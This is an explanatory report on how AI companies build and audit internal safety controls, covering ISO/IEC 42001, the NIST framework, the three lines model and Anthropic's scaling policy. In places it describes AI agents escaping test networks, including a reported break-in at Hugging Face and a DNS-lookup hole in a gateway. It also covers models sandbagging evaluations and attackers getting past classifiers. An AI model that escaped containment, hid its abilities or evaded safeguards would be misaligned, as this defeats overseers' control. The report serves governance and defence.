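# Internal safety controls in AI companies and their relation to technical standards

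## What internal safety control means in a company that builds AI

Internal control is the auditors' term for the rules, processes and technical measures an organisation uses to keep a risk within limits it has set. Examples include a bank requiring two signatures on every large payment and a hospital locking up its morphine and counting it at each change of shift. Companies that build advanced AI face newer risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or an AI system doing things its developers never allowed. The measures they take in response, from monitoring software to board committees, are also internal controls. Outside auditors and regulators may check these controls, but the company runs them and is responsible for them.

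The best-known definition comes from COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing associations. Its 2013 framework describes internal control as a process that directors, managers and other staff carry out to gain "reasonable assurance" that the organisation will meet its objectives. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adapts this idea in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), written for federal agencies but also offered to other organisations. A policy states what should happen and procedures carry it out, so a safety policy that nobody acts on does not control anything. The assurance is never absolute, and the GAO lists human error, collusion, faulty judgement, managers who override the rules and unsuitable objectives among the things that can defeat even a well-built system. Unsuitable objectives matter a good deal for AI, because a company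 can keep perfectly within a lax limit it set itself and still endanger other people.

### From a risk to a decision

Suppose a company wants to know how well its new AI agent can break into computers. (An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with tools, without a person directing each one.) The company gives the agent practice machines to attack on a closed network. The obvious risk is that the agent gets out of the network and attacks somebody else's real machine.

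The company starts by writing down a limit. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's survey of what leading developers were doing or considering, recommends basing limits on specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would reach the same verdict. For example, the limit could be that no connection leaves the test network for an address that isn't on an approved list. "The agent must stay contained" is too vague, because two people could look at the same logs and disagree about whether it had. The survey also recommends a buffer, a lower threshold that triggers action before the serious one is reached. Here the company might investigate every attempt to connect to an address off the list, whether or not it succeeds.

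The company then sets up controls. Some are preventive, such as a gateway that drops all traffic to addresses not on the list. Others are detective, such as software that logs each attempt to reach such an address and alerts an engineer, who has written instructions to halt the run. The GAO emphasizes prevention, which makes sense for an agent because an alert sent after the connection has gone through may come too late to prevent damage.

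Security staff then test the controls by trying to get out of the network themselves and by staging a fake breach to see whether the alarm goes off and how long the engineer takes to respond. Suppose they find that the gateway blocks web traffic but allows the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses, and that a program could smuggle data out inside those lookups. They record the hole, the date and the software version. Someone must then decide whether to continue, run a less risky test, or stop until the engineers have closed the hole. The head of the research team may want results by Friday, while the risk officer wants the run halted. The value of the whole arrangement depends heavily on which of them prevails, and on whether the company decided beforehand who would have the final say.

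### Design and operation

The hole in the gateway is a design deficiency. Under the GAO's definition, a control has a design deficiency if it would miss its objective even when it worked as intended, or if a necessary control is missing. An implementation deficiency is different, and might occur if engineers wrote a good rule but forgot to install it on one group of machines.

To judge operating effectiveness, an evaluator checks whether people applied the control as designed at the relevant times during a period, how consistently they applied it, and who applied it. A gateway fails this test if an engineer switched it off one afternoon to install software, even if its design is sound. An alarm also fails if it goes to a night-shift engineer who has no authority to halt the run, because the GAO considers a control deficient in operation when the person performing it lacks the authority or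 competence to perform it effectively.

A competent reviewer can learn much about a control's design from documents, a diagram and a few attempts at escape, but evaluating its operation takes months of logs. If an organisation used substantially different controls at different times, the GAO calls for a separate evaluation of each. This is difficult for an AI company that rebuilds its test environment for every new model, because each version may be replaced before it has built up much of a record.

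### Testing the model and testing the controls

A model evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw or whether it deceives its users. A test of controls examines the company's own arrangements. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a 2023 paper, likewise distinguishes audits of AI services and systems from audits of an organisation's internal controls.

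*AS 2201*, the standard for auditing financial controls set by the PCAOB, the US overseer of company auditors, warns that a material weakness in those controls may exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement. The accounts may be correct by luck. Similarly, an AI agent might complete a hundred test runs without leaving its network either because the gateway held or because the agent never tried it, and someone has to attack the gateway to find out which.

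Evaluating a model and auditing a company's controls also require different materials. The UK government recommended in 2023 that outside evaluators get enough time, versions of the model without its safeguards, and the means to train it further. An auditor of controls would have more use for access logs, incident records and minutes of the meeting where someone approved the run. If a model test is meant to find out whether an agent is a capable hacker, the company needs good evidence about its containment measures before the test begins.

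Autonomy makes internal safety control harder. An agent may take thousands of actions on a single task without stopping for a person to respond, as a chatbot does after each answer. Reviewing 2,000 commands at one minute each would take more than 33 hours. People therefore check samples or leave the monitoring to software, and by the time a person steps in, the agent may already have done something that person would have forbidden. Harm can also occur before release. The UK government warned that merely developing a high-risk system can do damage if the system leaks, is stolen, or causes harm when used inside the company. Testing can cause harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as the outside evaluator METR reported the following month.

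### Who does what: the three lines model

Many companies divide these duties according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains. The model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA published a new version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged. The first line does the work and manages its risks. The second line supplies expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and examines the other two.

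Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, identifies who these people would be in an AI company. The first line consists of research leads and product managers, with an executive above them, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He thinks one executive is usually better than two, because sharing the job dilutes responsibility. In the hacking test, the first line is the team that runs the agent and the engineers who build the gateway. The second line is the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, along with the lawyers and compliance staff, who advise but don't make decisions. Schuett observes that technical safety and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he would on balance avoid giving them this role. The third line is the internal audit team, which can do the checking itself or hire outsiders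 to attack the gateway.

Internal audit reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. Most members of that committee are part-time and not executives, so they depend on the executives for information about the people they oversee. If internal audit answered to the chief executive, a finding that a prized launch relied on an untested gateway would go first to the person with the most reason to withhold it. The IIA's 2020 text therefore makes the board responsible for hiring and firing the chief audit executive, approving the audit plan and its resources, and allowing private meetings without management. The board then has two reporting lines and, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), a more complete picture. It can also act on what it learns, since it can replace the chief executive.

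A chief risk officer may also have a line to the board, but this does not make the second line a third line. The IIA reasons that the second line is never fully independent because its advice and challenge are part of management's decision-making. Internal auditors protect their own independence by staying out of such decisions and not vouching for activities they recently ran. The drawback is that, under the model, internal auditors can tell the board that the gateway leaks, but they do not halt the run.

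It is unclear how well the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, although he cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75 per cent of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceived risk.

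Schuett also reviews critics of the model, who complain that first-line managers are rewarded for profit, that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge them, and that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show. The lack of skill is probably most serious in AI, where the people best able to judge whether a test network will contain an agent are often the people who built it. Schuett acknowledges these shortcomings but thinks how a company implements the model matters more than the model itself. When he wrote, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted it, although the big companies had internal audit teams.

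### Four things called a standard

Assurance, as the IIA defines it, involves comparing something with "established criteria", so an auditor examining the gateway needs something to compare it with. The terminology here is ambiguous because people use the word "standard" for at least four kinds of document.

A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for how an organisation is run. An auditor using such a standard can ask whether the company assessed the risk of an escape, put someone in charge of it and reviewed the results, but the standard does not specify how hard the gateway must be to get through.

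A product or test standard does settle such questions. It sets requirements for the product itself, or a method of measuring it, so that two laboratories testing the same product should get the same result. A containment standard would list the escape routes to try, how much effort to put into each, and which results count as a pass. Such standards depend on agreement about how to measure, and the UK government noted in 2023 that many relevant properties of AI models did not yet have an accepted evaluation method.

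A code of practice is a set of measures that a government, an industry body or a group of experts recommends to a whole field. A law may give companies a reason to follow the code, as with the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, or they may follow it only out of goodwill. The UK government's survey is weaker still, since it lists practices that companies can choose from and expressly does not mandate any combination of them.

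Finally, there are the company's own rules, including the published safety frameworks in which AI developers explain how they will handle severe risks. These can be stricter and more detailed than any public rules, but the company can rewrite them. An audit against them establishes whether the company followed its rules. Judging whether the rules were good enough requires a criterion from outside the company. Financial auditors have one, because the PCAOB tells them to use the same "suitable, recognized control framework" that management uses for its own evaluation, such as COSO's. An auditor of AI containment who has only the company's rules has no comparable basis for judging whether they are adequate.

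### Five questions to ask of any control

Controls in AI companies vary a great deal, but the same five questions apply to each of them.

1. Who writes the control? The team that runs the hacking test knows the likely escape routes best, and it is also the team with the deadline. The UK government suggested that the board sign off a company's policy on severe risks and that named individuals answer for key decisions.

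2. Against what criteria does anyone test it? The answer may be one of the four kinds of document above, or nothing firmer than the tester's judgement.

3. Who tests it? The PCAOB lets an outside auditor rely on the work of a company's own staff only so far as they are competent and objective, and expects the auditor to do more of the work personally as the risk attached to a control rises.

4. Who learns the result? It may stop with the team's manager, or go on to the board, the government or the public. The UK government recommended that developers inform the authorities when a model reaches a risk threshold, and again before deployment, once the safeguards are in place and the company has assessed the risk that remains.

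5. Who can stop the work? A pause needs someone with the authority to order it and a company that has prepared for one. For a model already on sale, the UK government's advice included warning customers in advance that they might lose some of their access. Without that kind of preparation, the person with the authority to halt a dangerous system may find it too expensive to use.

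## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST risk framework ask of a company

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how a company should organise its management of AI, and an outside firm can certify that the company has done so. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2023. National bodies adopt the text as their own, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it without deviations. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records that it became a European standard in 2026, though adoption alone brings no presumption of compliance with EU law. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services containing AI. Its requirements are so general partly because they cover both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool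 and a company that trains frontier models.

### From scope to correction

A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, if the system covers only part of a larger body, "organization" means only that part, and "top management" means the people who direct it. A company could include its customer chatbot and leave out the team that tests unreleased models. The head of the chatbot division would then have the leadership duties, and the board might never see any results.

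Those leaders adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign roles, responsibilities and authorities. When assigning roles for the hacking test described earlier, the company would name the person responsible for keeping the agent inside its network.

The company next carries out a risk assessment, estimating how likely the agent is to escape and what would follow. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where the effect may be good or bad, and notes that people often express a risk as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood. A separate impact assessment covers what the AI system could do to individuals, groups and society. The two assessments can produce very different results, since an escape that takes up an afternoon of the developer's time may do far more harm to the owner of the attacked machine.

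Companion documents help with both steps. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk but sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. For the outward-looking assessment, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC 42005, covers system failures and foreseeable misuse and includes a sample template.

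The company then chooses its controls. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 of them under nine objectives, which Riskprofs, a compliance website, summarises as policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and third parties. A company does not have to adopt all 38, but it must write a statement of applicability that justifies including or excluding each one, Mohandas explains in a post for Women in CyberSecurity. For example, a company that buys no AI components might exclude the controls on suppliers. The software vendor Hyperproof points out that the statement follows from the risk assessment. A company that underestimates a risk in that assessment can therefore also justify leaving out the control that would have dealt with it.

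Once the system is running, the company repeats its assessments, monitors the results and carries out internal audits. The standard requires the auditors to be objective and impartial, but they report to the relevant managers. This makes the audits weaker than the internal audit function the IIA describes, which reports directly to the board. Management then reviews how well the whole system is working. If anyone finds that the company has failed to meet a requirement, the company must correct the failure and address its cause. In the gateway example, it would correct the failure by closing the hole, and address the cause by finding out why nobody had checked for that kind of traffic and adding the check to every later test.

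ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, so a company with modest plans can be highly effective in this sense.

### How a company gets a certificate

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, which may itself be accredited. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor, reviewed the audit firm Sensiba's certification policies and audit process before approving it for ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier normally audits in two stages, first reviewing the company's documents and then checking whether the company does what they describe. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* lists interviews, system testing and document reviews as the ways auditors collect evidence.

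Certificates usually last three years, with surveillance audits in between. Google's quality management certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2026) follows this cycle, with the previous term ending in June 2024 and the current one in June 2027. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Yearly audits suit a company whose processes change slowly, but a frontier developer may use and discard several test environments between audits.

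At first the certifiers worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for firms that audit AI management systems, on the grounds that their auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality and AI risk. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, cites the newness of the market as a reason for setting specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. This is sensible, because an experienced auditor of factory quality systems may not know what a model evaluation is. However, ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors and does not add a technical test to the audit.

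### The four functions of the NIST framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, is looser than ISO/IEC 42001. Its use is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. The framework consists of outcomes, which are statements that should be true of a well-run organisation. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), counts 72 outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

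The Govern function covers the whole organisation. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff are trained and know their roles, and the company has practices for testing systems, identifying incidents and sharing information. The Map function covers a particular AI system's purpose, the people it could affect, and the likelihood and size of each effect. Under Map, the company also documents its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is prepared to bear.

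Under measure, the company tests and tracks the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. Under one outcome, it documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. Under another, it involves assessors who were not front-line developers of the system, although they may be its own employees. Finally, under manage, the company uses the results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed, and it chooses a response to each high-priority risk, such as reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting it.

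NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. The generative AI profile of 26 July 2024 proposes actions for twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, confabulation (confident false statements), and threats to information security. None of the twelve headings refers to an AI system that leaves its test environment, so a company worried about this would probably have to treat it as an information security risk. A draft profile on cybersecurity and AI may address this more directly. According to the accounting firm KPMG, NIST intends organisations to use that profile together with the AI framework and NIST's general cybersecurity framework. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

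The NIST framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a note on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). No second version had appeared by May 2026. The instructions do not affect the outcomes that matter most for containment, which concern risk tolerance, safety testing and the decision to proceed, so a company using version 1.0 for containment has little reason to wait.

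### One control written twice

A company that wants to forbid a model under test from reaching outside systems might write the following control under ISO/IEC 42001. Italics mark the parts the company chooses.

> *The head of model testing* is responsible for keeping models under test away from outside systems. Before *each series of tests*, her team assesses how likely a model is to get out and how that would affect the company and other people. The team treats the risk with *a gateway that blocks every address not on an approved list*, and checks it *by sending test traffic through it*. The machines log *all outgoing connections*. *An auditor from another department* examines the records *once a year*, management reviews the findings, and the team corrects any failure and its cause.

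The words outside the italics come from the standard's requirements on roles, assessment, treatment, audit, review and correction, except for those about checking the system and keeping event logs. These two are Annex A controls, which bind the company only if it includes them in its statement of applicability. The company would have trouble justifying their exclusion here, but it would settle that with its auditor.

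A version based on the NIST framework would put more weight on the limit and on the decision:

> The company tolerates *one escape in 1,000 test runs* and has documented this limit. *Before each series of tests*, it shows that the remaining risk is within the limit and that the system can fail safely. It measures how long *the engineer on call* takes to respond to a failure. *Two members of the security team* who did not develop the system take part in the assessment. *The chief technology officer* decides whether the work should proceed, and the company documents its response to the main risks.

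Both versions give the control an owner, a record and some kind of review. The second also has a definite point at which somebody must decide whether to proceed. NIST has published a table matching its outcomes to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For this decision, the table lists mainly guidance on responsible use, intended use, and the verification and validation of AI systems. These are among the controls that a company selects, so ISO/IEC 42001 requires the decision less firmly than it requires an audit.

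Neither document fits containment perfectly. NIST's safety outcome covers a system "to be deployed", and its monitoring outcome covers systems in production. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide or use products and services, though it extends to development. A company can apply either document to a model it has not released and may never release, but it has to decide to do so. The NIST table also pairs the security and resilience outcome with ISO/IEC 42001 guidance on data, roles, policies, impact assessment and design documents, none of which is about trying to break in or out. Many companies would deal with the gateway under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but that is also a management-system standard.

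The italicised parts largely determine whether the agent stays inside. For example, one company could set its tolerable failure rate at one escape in 100 runs and another at one in 10,000, and both could document their limits, keep good records and pass an audit. If each company ran exactly at its limit, and each run carried the same independent risk, the first would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one escape in 500 runs, and the second a chance of about 5 per cent.

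Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework specifies how much evidence a company needs to show that it is within its limit for agent escapes. If the true rate of escape is *p*, the chance of seeing no escape in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company needs roughly 3,000 runs without an escape, since 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> must be no greater than 0.05. Fifty such runs would support only the claim that the rate is below about 6 per cent. Both figures assume that the test runs resemble future ones and that the agent was really trying to escape. A containment standard would settle these matters, but these two documents leave them to the company, which could produce orderly documentation without ever considering them.

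### Which developers hold a certificate, and what it is worth

Several frontier developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though they describe its scope differently. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by ANAB, issued it for Anthropic's "AI management system", but the announcement does not list the products or teams covered. Anthropic also lists the standard among its credentials in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API.

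OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes a management system covering the company's "consumer and business AI products and models", in its role as a producer and provider of AI. Including models makes the scope broader than a list of products. The page carries a certification badge but gives no date. An independent tracker, StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), recorded the certificate on 10 June 2026, though OpenAI may have held it for some time by then. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) matches products to several security standards but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so it gives customers little help in working out how the certificate applies to a particular service.

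Google's certificate covers named products, which Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Manfra (2024), the head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, announced the certificate on 18 December 2024. Other cloud companies that sell access to frontier models have similar certificates. AWS's announcement covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Microsoft has a certificate for the models in its Azure AI Foundry service, including those from OpenAI. The first certificates of AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic predate ISO/IEC 42006.

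A certificate is good evidence that, within its scope, an accredited outside body found assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and a working cycle of audit and correction. Anthropic describes its own as "independent validation" that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is fair if read as a claim about the framework only. The certificate does not establish that a particular model is safe or that a particular test network will remain secure. Speeki, a firm that works in this market, warns that certification does not mean anybody has approved or validated every individual AI system, and that companies should make this clear to boards, regulators and customers, which a product page showing only a badge does not do.

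A company can pass a process standard with a weak limit of its own choosing, so such standards can seem to certify only paperwork. Google Cloud acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls". StackPosture recorded OpenAI's certificate a month before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The break-in does not prove that OpenAI breached the standard, since a conforming company can suffer a failure as long as it responds properly. OpenAI's short public description of the certificate's scope also does not make clear whether it includes the environment in which the evaluation ran. But it would have been a mistake to treat the certificate as assurance about containment.

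A good reply to this complaint is that a technical test does not determine what a company does about the result. Suppose a contractor finds the hole in the gateway and reports it in a chat channel. If nobody owns the control, nobody has to close the hole. If nobody keeps a record, the same hole may return with the next version of the test environment. If there is no review, a head of research who wants quick results will probably be able to proceed with the hole still open. A strict containment standard would have the same weakness in a company where no one had to act on a failed test. ISO/IEC 42001 rightly requires ownership, records and review, which are dull but may be what a young, fast-growing company most often lacks.

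Letting companies set their own criteria is easier to defend as a requirement than as a basis for a certificate. A serious company can set a demanding limit, such as 3,000 test runs against a skilled attacker without a failure, which gives its auditors something concrete to check. Another can write only that the gateway should be "appropriately secure". Both may receive the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a customer can't tell from it which company set the stricter criteria.

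## Safety frameworks with capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to decide how dangerous a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. Frontier developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks. Most frameworks focus on a few severe risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, and leave everyday harms to other policies.

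### How a capability threshold works

Under such a framework, a company names a danger and describes the capability that would make it real, called the capability threshold. It tests each new model for that capability and commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches the threshold. If it doesn't have them, it commits to withholding the model from release or stopping its training.

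For the hacking agent described earlier, the danger might be that criminals use it against hospitals. The threshold could be the ability to find an unknown flaw in a well-defended system and exploit it without human help. The company tests the agent on practice systems and counts how many it breaks into. If the count is high enough, the company adds filters that block requests for attack code and tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to run the model elsewhere. If testers get past the filters, the company delays the release.

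The danger and the safeguards need separate measurements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure of the danger a key risk indicator and a measure of the safeguards a key control indicator. Ideally, a company would also state its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, and use a risk model to show why the safeguards keep the risk within that tolerance.

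Tests can easily understate what a model can do. Evaluators may give it poor instructions or too few attempts, and a sufficiently advanced model might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both strengthened their safeguards once they could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold, without waiting for proof.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, and OpenAI followed with a trial version that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks and set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary,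 and each company chooses its own thresholds. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published a framework.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its rules were fairly exact, and after a year Anthropic (2026) listed the ones it had not met. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy mentioned.

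Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval from three months to six. It also replaced pre-specified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That reason is fair, but the change made compliance harder for outsiders to check, because judging whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold takes specialist knowledge that checking a three-month deadline does not.

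In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The protections include stronger security for the model's weights and classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the threat came mainly from large numbers of outside users getting past the filters. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can change its own requirement just before it has to meet it.

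Another threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

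#### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) announced the rewrite on 24 February. The company amended it four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
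- being able to carry out serious sabotage in a setting where people rely heavily on AI;
- automating or dramatically speeding up research, above all AI research.

None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, the danger that OpenAI's framework would bring to the fore a few months later.

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ a good deal. For new types of weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse the model. That would probably need considerably tighter security. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

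Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its plans for improvement. The goals are public and Anthropic grades itself on them, but they are "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method of bypassing its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its reward programmes. This kind of goal is useful because it has a deadline and a basis for comparison, although Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and judged the result.

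Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They describe the threats Anthropic considers, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in use and the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. They cover all publicly available models and some internal ones, at a minimum any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Covering internal models partly fills a gap in frameworks that concentrate on release.

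#### Who decides at Anthropic

A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant training and release decisions, checks that major contracts fit the policy, interprets unclear passages and receives reports of breaches. Specialists draft each Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

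Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose trustees hold no shares in the company. The two bodies therefore ordinarily learn of a decision after management has made it. They must give explicit approval only when the case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers already create. Requiring approval in this case is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a rival that is behaving worse. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

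In terms of the three lines model, the Responsible Scaling Officer is a second-line risk officer with unusual power to approve decisions. The same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and may receive complaints about it, which combines duties that auditors prefer to separate. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting staff complain to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. It also promises to share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees. The third line is much less clear, because the policy provides for regular internal reviews of its implementation but not for an independent unit to conduct them and report to the board.

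Outside checks are also limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review could establish that the right people signed a report, but not that the report estimated the risk well. Anthropic must get an external review of a report's substance only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Anthropic aims to do more than this minimum.

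A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It can do so by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double both its expected rate and its fastest previous sustained rate, and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in computing power and efficiency combined, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

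Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the second test is not met if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic reasons that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. But by then its researchers could depend heavily on AI systems that nobody outside the company had been required to examine.

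### The dropped pledge to pause

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 removed that commitment, which Anthropic explains by pointing to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while developers with weaker protections carried on, those developers would set the pace of development, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

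Three conditional commitments replaced the pledge. First, if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their overall risk reduction. Third, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic can also pause in other circumstances under the policy.

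Critics objected both to the content of the change and to Anthropic making it at all. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reported that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the abandoned commitment among his complaints about Anthropic. Calvin also complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used internally.

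The person who led the drafting of the new policy defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made commitments it could not go back on, but argues that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. GovAI, a research organisation, thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow in practice. It adds that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

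GovAI is right that a promise nobody will keep has little value as a control, and may be worse than none if governments rely on it. But the replacement also has weaknesses. The first commitment requires clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which rivals have good reason to hide, and it lapses when one of them catches up, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The old pledge was also useful inside the company. Anthropic says earlier versions of the policy forced different teams to finish safety work they might otherwise have put off, and it hopes the roadmap will do the same. However, the roadmap's goals are only public targets, and missing one can embarrass the company but can't delay a release.

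Anthropic has since slowed down without such an obligation. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than to any incident. He also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy earlier that month. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will slow down without a binding pledge, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a competitor were a month ahead.

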